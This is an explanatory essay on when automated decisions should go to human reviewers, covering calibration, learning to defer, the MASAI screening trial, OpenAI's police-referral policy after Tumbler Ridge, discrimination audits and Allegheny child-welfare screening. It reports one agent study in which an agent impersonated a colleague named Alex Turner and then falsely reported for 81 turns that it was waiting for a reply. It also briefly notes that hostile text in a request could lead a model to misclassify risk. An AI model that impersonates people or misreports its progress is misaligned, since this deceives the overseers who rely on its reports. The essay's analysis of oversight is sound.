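
When there are too few reviewers to check every case, the city should rank cases by the expected saving per minute of review. If all cases take the same time and a mistake in any of them does the same harm, this means starting with the highest p. If two cases take equally long but the harm differs, a 10 percent chance of a €6,000 mistake should be reviewed before a 20 percent chance of a €600 one, even though the second case has the higher p.

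The city also needs a rule for cases that nobody reaches in time. If the software's decision takes effect when a deadline passes, the software ends up deciding escalated cases whenever reviewers are too busy. If the case stays on hold, the applicant waits for money that she may need for rent.

### Calibration

All of these calculations use p, which is only an estimate. A system is *calibrated* if its estimates match how often it is wrong. It should be wrong on about 5 percent of the claims to which it assigns a 5 percent chance of error.

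Suppose the city's software reports a 3 percent chance of error on a group of claims but gets 9 percent of them wrong. Because the reported figure is below the 4.8 percent threshold, the claims go out unreviewed, and the city loses about €15 on each compared with sending it to a fairly good reviewer. An underconfident system also wastes money, by filling the review queue with cases that are almost certainly right.

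*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that the true probabilities are usually unknown in real problems, and describes a method that learns where to reject during training.

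A deployer can often correct a miscalibrated score without changing the system, by grouping past cases by score, having people establish the right answer for each, and replacing each group's score with its observed error rate. In the example above, "3 percent" would become "9 percent", and those claims would go to reviewers. The correction matters most near the threshold, since a claim whose score changes from 30 to 50 percent goes to review either way.

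Calibrated scores are useful for escalation only if they also separate the cases that are likely to be wrong from the rest. If 10 percent of all claims are wrong and the software gives every claim a 10 percent chance of being wrong, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the city cannot use them to choose which claims to review.

### Confident errors and unfamiliar cases

Some wrong outputs have a low p, and no reasonable threshold will catch them. In the case of the man with the outdated warehouse job, the register was wrong, but nothing in the software's calculation was uncertain.

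The estimate of p may also be unreliable for unfamiliar cases. A system trained on the records of people with ordinary employment may still produce a confident score for someone who earns her living through three delivery apps, because its estimate of p comes from the same limited data as its answer. Circumstances can also change after the system goes into use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that performance can decline when the data shift, even if there is no obvious system failure and measures such as processor and memory use look normal.

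p is harder to estimate for language models. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, which measures how likely the wording is. That probability can be high for a false statement, or low for a true one that could be phrased many other ways. Deployers therefore often use the substitutes mentioned earlier, such as reference documents and repeated questions.

*Agents*, language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, add another difficulty because an error may enter long before the final answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Something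 flagged a problem in only 31 percent of runs, so a rule that waited for a flag before calling a person would have missed the other 69 percent.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nothing in the run raised an alarm. Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges reading the unused evidence could have caught many of the failures, but they did not test this on live systems. Their figures are also of limited use for setting an escalation rule. Every run in the sample had failed, so the figures don't show how often successful runs raise false alarms. Claude, a language model, labelled the runs, with high confidence for only 38 of the 95.

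#### Random checks on cases that passed

Random audits of cases that the rule did not escalate can find errors the system made with high confidence. If staff instead pick cases that look odd, they will tend to find the kinds of error they already expect.

Suppose the city reviews the riskiest 300 cases each day and lets the other 9,700 through. Each day its auditors check a random 20 of those 9,700, which takes four hours at 12 minutes per case. After 22 working days they have checked 440 cases and found 9 errors, or about 2 percent. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 4 percent. If it is 2 percent, about 200 errors a day go unnoticed, while reviewers fix 45. Errors are much more common among the 300 reviewed cases, but most are still among the 9,700 let through because that group is so much larger.

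Even this may be too optimistic. If the auditors also catch only 60 percent of the errors in the cases they check, the true rate is nearer 3.4 percent. They would catch more by looking beyond the original file, for example by phoning the employer, but each check would take longer than 12 minutes. Even if auditors check 300 cases perfectly and find no errors, as many as 1 percent of the cases that passed could still be wrong.

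The city can check a larger share of cases in some groups, such as claims from people with unusual jobs. If it samples one in 50 of those claims and one in 1,000 of the rest, each error it finds in the first group represents about 50 errors, and each error in the second represents about 1,000. Every case, including those with the lowest p, needs some chance of being selected.

Random checks also supply the data for recalibration. Without them, the city learns the right answer mainly for cases it escalated, so it can't tell whether claims scored at 1 percent are really that safe.

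### Learning to defer

The threshold formula uses one catch rate for all cases, but reviewers catch errors more reliably in some cases than others. Suppose the city's caseworkers catch 80 percent of errors in claims from self-employed people, because they know how to read tax returns, but only 10 percent in claims with foreign payslips. With f at 2 percent and c/L at 0.01, the threshold is 3.7 percent for self-employed claims and 25 percent for claims with foreign payslips. If the software estimates a 10 percent chance of error for one claim of each kind, only the self-employed person's claim should go to a caseworker, at least until the city hires someone who can read foreign payslips.

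*Learning to defer* trains a model to account for the person's likely errors as well as its own when deciding whether to pass a case to them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) trains the model to reduce the errors of the two together, and shows that ordinary rejection learning is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case. In one of its examples, a model is bad at detecting a form of melanoma that lacks pigment. The model's uncertainty would normally be a reason to call a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting that form, the model should answer anyway.

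*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when reviewing costs nothing, the ideal rule is for the model to defer if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the threshold above with c set to zero, except that r and f can differ from case to case.

Training a model together with its deferral rule can work better than training the model first and then comparing its accuracy with the expert's on each kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag show this with a constructed example. There are two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. The model can only separate yes from no with a straight line, so when it is trained on all the cases, it fits one line to both groups and does badly on each. Training it with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and learn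 to handle the smaller group well.

Their method gives the model one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible answers. Write q for the probability that the model puts on an output. For each past case, training minimises:

−log q(right answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

The first term pushes the model towards the right answer. The second pushes it towards deferring, but only on cases that the expert got right. Over many cases, the model learns to defer where the expert has usually been right. When making a decision, it defers if "defer" scores at least as high as every answer.

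This requires the expert's decision and the right answer for the same cases, which a deployer may not have. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data and simulated decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on images, hate speech and chest X-rays, with synthetic experts for the X-rays. Such tests can show that the method works when the expert's strengths are stable, but the city's caseworkers change jobs, learn and get tired. Later research has worked on some of these problems. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on missing expert answers and on controlling how much work goes to each expert.

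Learning to defer can also leave some groups with less human review. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer to the doctor less often on that group. This may well reduce errors, but those patients would get less human attention because the doctor treats them badly, and the hospital would have less reason to deal with the doctor's bias.

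### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that a score can safely be used to direct human attention comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could be used to select the mammograms that need a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images, and radiologists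 were told to look at the marks only after reading the image themselves. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

The score measures the chance of cancer, not the chance that a decision is wrong. It serves a similar purpose here because a radiologist is more likely to miss a cancer in a group where cancers are common.

The software was meant to put about a tenth of examinations in each score group, but only 7.2 percent of the women in the AI group received a 10. A deployer that plans its staffing from a supplier's figures could easily be wrong by this much, and if more cases than expected needed review, it would be short of reviewers.

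| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Women in the analysis** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **False positives** | 772 | 765 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' workload fell by 44 percent, and they found 29 percent more cancers with almost the same number of false positives. They still used their own judgment about whom to call back. Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists called back only 38.9 percent of the women in the highest-risk category, roughly the top 1 percent of scores, although their instructions were to call back everyone in it except obvious false positives.

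Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,000 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. Examinations scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group, or about one cancer for every 14 examinations with that score. The other 36 cancers were in examinations with lower scores, and the trial would have missed all of them if no radiologist had read those examinations. Radiologists had to read about 200 examinations scored 8 or 9 to find one cancer, and about 5,000 scored 7 or below. Adding a second reader for that last group would have required more than 30,000 extra readings to look for cancers the first reader had missed.

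These figures leave out cancers not found at screening. Some of them appear later as *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI support, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Screening detected 80.5 percent of the cancers eventually diagnosed in the AI-supported group, against 73.8 percent in the other group, a statistically significant difference.

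Better software may not find many of the cancers that screening still misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version that MASAI used with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent, but the share stayed at about 45 percent for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A deployer that tests new software only on errors its reviewers have already caught could see a similar improvement even if the software still misses as many of the other errors as before.

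MASAI doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing who gets a second reader. The radiologists also saw the risk scores and the marks on the images, and the trial did not test these separately. The researchers showed the scores hoping that radiologists would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. If this worked, the score changed r and f as well as the choice of cases. The setting was also favourable, since most of the 16 radiologists were experienced and all readings took place at one centre.

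A city that wanted to copy MASAI would need to keep at least one person on every claim. The trial compared one reader with two, so it provides no direct evidence for letting low-scoring cases through with no reader. The researchers could also learn about missed cancers from later diagnoses. But if the city wrongly rejects someone who never complains, it will probably learn of the mistake only if an auditor happens to pick that claim.

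## Categories that always go to a person, and the case of discrimination

A confidence threshold sends a case to a person when the system is fairly likely to be wrong. This isn't enough when a missed error would do so much harm that even a small chance of one justifies a review. Severity categories, which always go to a person, are meant for these cases.

### Why a tiny chance of error is enough

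Suppose the city's software also reads the messages that people attach to their benefit claims, and files most of them without any action. A few are serious, such as a report that a child is living with a violent adult. The city puts the loss from filing one of those away at €50,000. If a reviewer wrongly reverses a correct "no action" and sends out a social worker for nothing, the loss is €500. A review costs €5, and the reviewers have a catch rate of 60 percent and a false-override rate of 2 percent. (All of these figures are invented.)

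The threshold calculation works as before, except that the two kinds of mistake now have different losses. Review is worth it when:

p × 0.6 × 50,000 > 5 + (1 − p) × 0.02 × 500

This is true once p exceeds about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. If every mistake cost €500, the threshold would be 4.8 percent, nearly a hundred times as high.

Almost any message could have a one in 2,000 chance of hiding something serious. To leave a group of messages unread, the city would need good evidence that the chance was lower, which would require its auditors to check about 6,000 of them without finding a missed harm. Sending the whole category to a person is simpler. The reviewers' quality makes little difference to this choice, because even if they caught only 20 percent of errors, the threshold for review would still be just 0.15 percent.

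Reviewing a harmless message costs €15 on average, including the occasional needless visit, while reviewing one with a 1 percent chance of hiding a serious harm saves about €285. The city can therefore afford many reviews of harmless messages, if it has the staff.

### The parts of a severity rule

"Serious cases go to a person" is too vague to run an office on. The city's rule might look like this:

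| Part | The city's rule for messages about danger or discrimination |
|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The sender ticks "someone is in danger" or "I was treated unfairly because of who I am", or a language model finds either in the text |
| **Queue** | Separate from ordinary claims, with danger ahead of everything else |
| **Reviewer** | A caseworker trained in child protection or discrimination law, who can suspend a decision |
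| **Time limit** | One hour for danger, two working days for discrimination |
| **Second reviewer** | Must agree before anyone closes a danger message without action |
| **If nobody answers** | The duty manager gets the message, and existing benefits continue |

The trigger should not depend entirely on a language model. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business on supervising AI agents, warns that hostile text in a request could cause a model to classify it as low-risk. It recommends letting fixed rules decide, with a model's assessment as an optional addition that the rules re-check. But a rule based on keywords won't recognise "they never approve anyone from our street" as an allegation of discrimination. The city gets some of the benefit of both methods by letting the model add messages to the queue but never remove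 them.

Under *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reviewers should have suitable qualifications, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. Independence matters more for severity cases than for routine ones, because a reviewer who finds discrimination is accusing their own employer. A caseworker who reports to the manager responsible for the software has a reason to find nothing wrong.

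If nobody answers, AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or to management, or falling back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the operation. Blocking is safe when an agent tries to delete a database but much less safe for a report of violence, where doing nothing is the harm the rule was meant to prevent. The city has to choose the default for each category based on who would be hurt while the case waits.

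#### The two-person check on biometric identification

The EU's AI Act contains a severity rule for remote biometric identification, in which software matches people's faces or other physical features against a database, often at a distance and without their involvement. Under Article 14(5), regardless of the software's confidence, a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

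If each person wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 percent. But if each also rejects 10 percent of true matches, the pair will lose 19 percent of them, because either person can reject a match. The AI Act's requirement that both people confirm a match therefore means more missed matches but fewer innocent people stopped in the street. The city's rule for danger messages instead uses a second reviewer to make it harder to take no action.

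The word "separately" matters because a second person who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may well agree out of deference, and the 4 percent then rises towards 20. Even two people who never speak can make the same mistake if the two faces look alike. The requirement also has a large exception. EU or national law can lift it where two checks are deemed disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match does the most damage.

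### When the trigger misses cases or floods the queue

A severity category protects only the cases that a person or system recognises as belonging to it. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 messages the city receives each day are serious. By the city's own figures, people should read all 10,000. Each day, the reviews would cost €50,000 and the needless visits about €100,000, but reviewers would prevent 12 harms worth €600,000. But at 12 minutes per message, this would take more than 330 reviewers, and the city has ten.

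It therefore relies on a classifier to pick out the serious messages. Suppose the classifier flags 18 of the 20, along with 280 harmless ones. The ten reviewers have just enough time to read these 298 messages properly in a day, and at a catch rate of 60 percent they act on about 11 of the 18 serious ones. No person sees the two serious messages that the classifier missed.

After a scandal over one of those two, managers might make the classifier more sensitive. It would then flag 19 of the 20, but also 1,000 harmless messages. Reviewers would have three and a half minutes for each message, and more than 98 percent of the messages would be harmless. If their catch rate fell to 20 percent under this pressure, they would act on about four serious messages a day, down from 11. Anyone who counted only the messages the classifier missed would see this as an improvement.

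Random audits work for ordinary errors but are too slow here. Auditors who check 20 unflagged messages a day would find a serious one about once every 240 working days. The city would learn more by planting test messages, including some that describe danger indirectly or in another language, and counting how many reach a reviewer.

### Tumbler Ridge

A severity rule can also fail after the case has reached a person. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The German broadcaster DW reported that the victims were her mother and stepbrother, five children and a teacher. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police.

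OpenAI's published procedure had two stages, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. Software flagged conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to hurt others, and a human reviewer could then report the user to the police if the threat was imminent. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stated threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

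The first stage worked in this case. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, citing the *Wall Street Journal*'s original story, reports that about a dozen employees then debated what to do, and that some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence. OpenAI says it found no credible or imminent planning. It closed the account and took no further action.

Outsiders could not tell whether the staff misapplied the rule or the rule was too strict. In late February, BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reported that OpenAI had not shown the conversations to the public or the Canadian government. The rule required the danger to be both credible and imminent, so someone who describes shootings for days without naming a place or date may not meet it.

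#### The argument over referrals

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a later *Wall Street Journal* account, based on unnamed sources, of how OpenAI set its criteria. In the summer of 2025, staff from investigations, operations, policy and legal reviewed about ten cases together. OpenAI was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year, and the investigators wanted to refer many more. The legal team argued for users' privacy, and the company worried that police arriving unannounced would distress a young person and their family.

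One of the ten or so cases shows why the staff disagreed. A teenager in Texas had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. This doesn't prove that the decision was right, because most cases can end well even when a rule is too lax.

Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that users also discuss it in fictional, historical and political ways. Suppose the company referred to the police every account with a 1 percent chance of leading to an attack, and the police stopped one in ten of the attackers they were warned about. Preventing one attack would take 1,000 referrals, 990 of them about people who were never going to hurt anyone. Many people would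 accept this to prevent a school shooting, but whether it is acceptable depends heavily on what the police do when they arrive.

A referral might not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The police already knew of the shooter's mental health problems, and had taken guns from her home and later returned them (Jones and Acharya, 2026, *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures*).

#### What OpenAI changed

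On 26 February OpenAI wrote to Canada's minister for AI that it had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police. In the letter, quoted in Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, OpenAI said the threshold was now "more flexible" because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. OpenAI said it would refer the June 2025 account if it found that account today. It said it had made the change "several months ago" but did not answer Global News' questions about exactly when.

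Mental health and behavioural specialists now also help with difficult cases, BetaKit reports. OpenAI promised to give the Canadian police a direct contact, regularly check the thresholds in its detection software, and get better at recognising banned users who return. It had responded in June by banning the shooter, but this did not keep her off ChatGPT. After the shooting, the company discovered that she had opened a second account. The minister said he had not yet seen a detailed plan.

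OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 25 times as many as the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources described. The two figures may not count the same things, and OpenAI gave no baseline. The total also can't show whether the extra referrals were good ones. To judge that, OpenAI would have to learn from the police what they found, and regular reports are due to start only in early 2027.

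No court has settled whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. British Columbia and the local school board sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that nobody has yet applied the duty at the centre of the case to an AI company. If the claim succeeds, companies that review conversations could become liable for what their reviewers decide not to report, which would give them a reason to refer far more people or to review less.

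### Why one file rarely shows discrimination

Alleged discrimination is an obvious category to send to a person because of its severity, but reviewing a single file works less well for discrimination than for threats. A reviewer can usually recognize a threat from the message alone, but often has to compare many decisions to detect discrimination.

Suppose an employer's software selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group for interview and 210 of 1,000 from another. The selection rates are 30 and 21 percent, a ratio of 0.70. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign that a selection process needs examining. With groups of this size, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

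If the second group had been selected at the same rate as the first, 90 more of its members would have had interviews. Those 90 are among the group's 790 rejections, but the reviewer can't tell which they are. Each file may contain a plausible reason for rejection, such as a gap between jobs or a middling test score, and she can't see that the software selected someone from the other group despite the same gap. She could review all 790 carefully and agree with every one, and the ratio would still be 0.70.

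The ratio alone does not prove discrimination either. Suppose an employer selects 40 percent of applicants from each group for one job and 10 percent for another. If 667 of 1,000 applicants from the first group apply for the job with the higher selection rate, but only 367 of 1,000 from the second group do, the employer selects 300 people from the first group and 210 from the second, even though it treats the groups identically for each job. An investigator would have to look at each job separately before drawing a conclusion, and a reviewer with one file cannot do that.

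### Complaints, paired tests and group alarms

A *complaint trigger* sends any allegation of discrimination to a person. The rule is easy to write and gives the applicant a hearing, but rejected applicants rarely know how others were treated. If 2 percent of the 790 complain, the employer gets about 16 complaints, of which on average only about two come from the 90. The reviewer will find nothing odd in most of the files and may conclude that the complaints are unfounded.

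The trigger works better if a complaint leads to a comparison as well as a new case file. The reviewer would pull the records of similarly qualified applicants from the other group and compare their outcomes with the complainant's. This could also reveal a cause shared by several complaints, which the Dutch welfare office described earlier might miss.

*Paired tests* change only a protected trait, such as race or sex, and check whether the output changes. Researchers used them on human employers long before they used them on software. In a 2004 study, résumés with typically White names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of three language models that rank résumés against a job description. The researchers added names and club memberships that signalled race, then looked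 at which résumés ranked in the top tenth. In comparisons between White and Black men, about 83 percent of those places went to White men, for both high- and low-status jobs.

A deployer can run such a test before it rejects anybody, without knowing any real applicant's race. But software that isn't given names will pass, even if it lowers people's scores for a postcode or type of school that correlates closely with race. Names are also an imperfect signal of race, which is why Wilson and colleagues added the club memberships.

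*Group-level alarms* monitor results. The employer might compare groups' selection rates for each job every month, and open an audit whenever the ratio falls below 0.80 and a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The auditor then checks whether the gap remains in a fair comparison, runs paired tests on real applications, and looks for the input that causes it. If she finds discrimination, the employer has to reopen all the rejections it may have affected, since nobody knows which 90 people were rejected because of it.

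These alarms need data that a deployer may not have. Many employers don't record race, and guessing it from names introduces errors. Small employers also have too few applicants for a reliable check. If each group had 100 applicants instead of 1,000, with the same rates of 30 and 21 percent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. In a University of Washington (2024) article about an earlier audit of résumé screening, the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan warned that small companies might adopt such systems to save effort. Those companies can hardly detect bias from their own results, so they depend on paired tests by the developer or outside researchers.

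### What people do with biased recommendations

*Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, lists correcting AI bias among the purposes of human oversight. Two large experiments have tested whether people correct such bias.

#### Professionals in Italy and Germany

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or paid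 back more.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that left those traits out. The researchers told people which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference. People followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. With both, they chose the applicant the AI recommended most strongly only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

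Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. On their own, they favoured women and Germans. The generic AI made them choose Italians less often. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not change the German professionals' preference for Germans.

The effect of the generic AI on gender bias is less clear. According to the conference paper, it turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. According to the results chapter of the full report on the same experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), it reduced the bias against men overall, with a reversal only among male professionals.

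Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Bankers with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid 110 units on average, but would have got 120 by following its advice. This may exaggerate the AI's advantage, because the researchers didn't test it on a separate set of applicants. Without an AI, the professionals did no better than random selection. In this experiment, the professionals who overrode the software were partly replacing the preferences in its recommendations with their own, but a company that saw its staff depart from the software in 45 percent of cases might take this as a sign of careful review.

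In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. A written rule might help, provided the employer's guidelines are not the source of the bias.

#### The University of Washington study

Wilson and colleagues found much closer agreement with the machine. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States, most of whom were not recruiters. In each, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five men for an interview. Two candidates were White, two shared another race or ethnicity (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The other four had equally good work histories, so a participant who avoided the fifth had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

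The recommendations were simulated so that the researchers could control the bias. The moderate versions copied the rates from the three language models, or reversed them, and the severe versions recommended only one group. For high-status jobs, the results were:

| Simulated AI | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants choosing a White majority |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | – | 49% |
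| **Neutral** | 50% | 49% |
| **Moderately favours White men** | 74% | 75% |
| **Severely favours White men** | 100% | 90% |
| **Moderately favours the other group** | 26% | 25% |
| **Severely favours the other group** | 0% | 9% |

Participants without an AI treated the groups alike, while those with a moderately biased one reproduced its bias almost exactly. When the AI severely favoured one group for high-status jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor in quality still shifted a long way towards that group.

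The study's design may make following the AI look worse than it was. All four serious candidates were suitable, so the résumés gave participants no reason to disagree with the AI, and agreeing always produced a good shortlist. A reviewer with one of the 790 rejections is in a similar position and also sees nothing wrong. The study does not show that people would follow a biased AI if that meant passing over a clearly better candidate. The Joint Research Centre's professionals saw real differences between applicants, had money at stake and had just written down their own preferences, which may explain why they followed the AI so much less.

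#### Evidence that reviewers reduce bias

There is weak evidence that people correct an AI's bias. In the Washington study, participants departed slightly from the most extreme recommendations. In about 10 to 15 percent of those cases, they made most of their selections from the group the AI had rejected. They did not do this when the bias was moderate, the level the researchers had measured in real models. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people reduce a machine's bias or add to it.

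A short exercise beforehand may help. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status. Some employers use the test in bias training. Participants who took it were up to 13 percent more likely to pick candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. But none of the direct comparisons between the groups was statistically significant, so the effect needs another experiment before it can justify buying the training.

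In the Joint Research Centre's full report, the professionals' preference for women partly offset the generic AI's preference for men, but only because the two biases happened to be in opposite directions. On nationality, German professionals and the generic AI were biased in the same direction, and the AI made the result worse.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the final decisions for bias, as well as testing the software. The German professionals who received the fair AI's recommendations continued to favour Germans. A group-level alarm that checked only those recommendations would have missed this bias, because the software never used nationality.

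## Child protection: welfare screening and reports of abuse material

Mistakes in child protection are harder to undo than a wrongly refused housing benefit, which a city can pay later. Dismissing a true report leaves a child in danger, while acting on a false one may lead to investigators visiting a family, or to a father losing his email account and becoming a police suspect. Changing a threshold mostly reduces one of these harms by increasing the other, so a lot depends on whether reviewers can tell true reports from false ones.

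### What the Allegheny tool predicts

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls of concern about children each year, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025). State law requires an investigation when a call alleges abuse as the law defines it. For other calls, most of which allege neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate the family (*screen in*), and a supervisor decides.

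Since August 2016, child welfare screening staff in Allegheny County have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on county records such as earlier welfare reports and criminal cases. The county had found that its staff were screening out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screening in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

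The first version of the tool used two models. One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Screeners saw a single score from 1 to 20, the highest that any child in the household received from either model. The county later dropped the model that predicted repeat reports because, as Allegheny County DHS (2024) acknowledges, a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The score now estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years.

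Removal is an official decision, so the tool predicts what caseworkers and judges will do, and only indirectly whether anyone is hurting the child. If caseworkers and judges have been too quick to remove children from some kinds of family, the model will predict more removals for those families. Because the tool uses the highest score in the household, a family with five children has five chances of a high score.

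In April 2024 the county had two default rules:

| Score | Children in the household | Default | What the screener sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **18–20** | At least one under 16 | Investigate | A "high-risk" label instead of a number |
| **1–12** | All aged 7 or over | Do not investigate | A "low-risk" label |
| **Any other case** | | None | The number |

Supervisors can override either default. The age limit in the low-risk rule works a little like a severity category, since a report about a six-year-old can't be dismissed by default, however low its score. If the supervisor decides to investigate, the investigator never sees the score, so the tool can't influence her view of the family.

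Supervisors do use their power to override, though the figures vary. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with 61 percent of the automatic screen-ins between December 2016 and November 2018 and overrode the rest. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that supervisors screened out only 21 percent of the children whom the tool marked for mandatory investigation. The figures may differ partly because the 2022 study counted children instead of reports and used scores that the county had later corrected.

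### When the tool showed the wrong score

The county had to correct those scores because, during the tool's first year and a half, database queries sometimes returned zeros for family information that was in the records. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The fault created a rare natural experiment, because researchers could never have given child-protection staff false scores on purpose.

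De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including some from before the tool was introduced. Once the tool was in use during this period, a high enough foster-care score marked a report as a "mandatory screen-in", which a screener could dismiss only with a supervisor's approval.

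| Reports after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| **Marked mandatory** | 66% |
| **Marked mandatory only because of a wrong score** | 57% |
| **Shown as 11–15, correct score higher** | almost 60% |
| **Shown as 11–15, all others** | around 30% |

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated those with understated scores about twice as often as the rest. Had they followed the score alone, the rates would have been the same. Among reports that should have triggered a mandatory investigation, the investigation rate hardly changed with the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. Workers had other evidence of danger because they could see the family's records and had heard the allegation.

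De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers did not ignore the tool, although doing so could have produced the same pattern. Before the tool arrived, workers investigated 58 percent of the reports for which it would have made investigation mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71 percent of such reports, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent.

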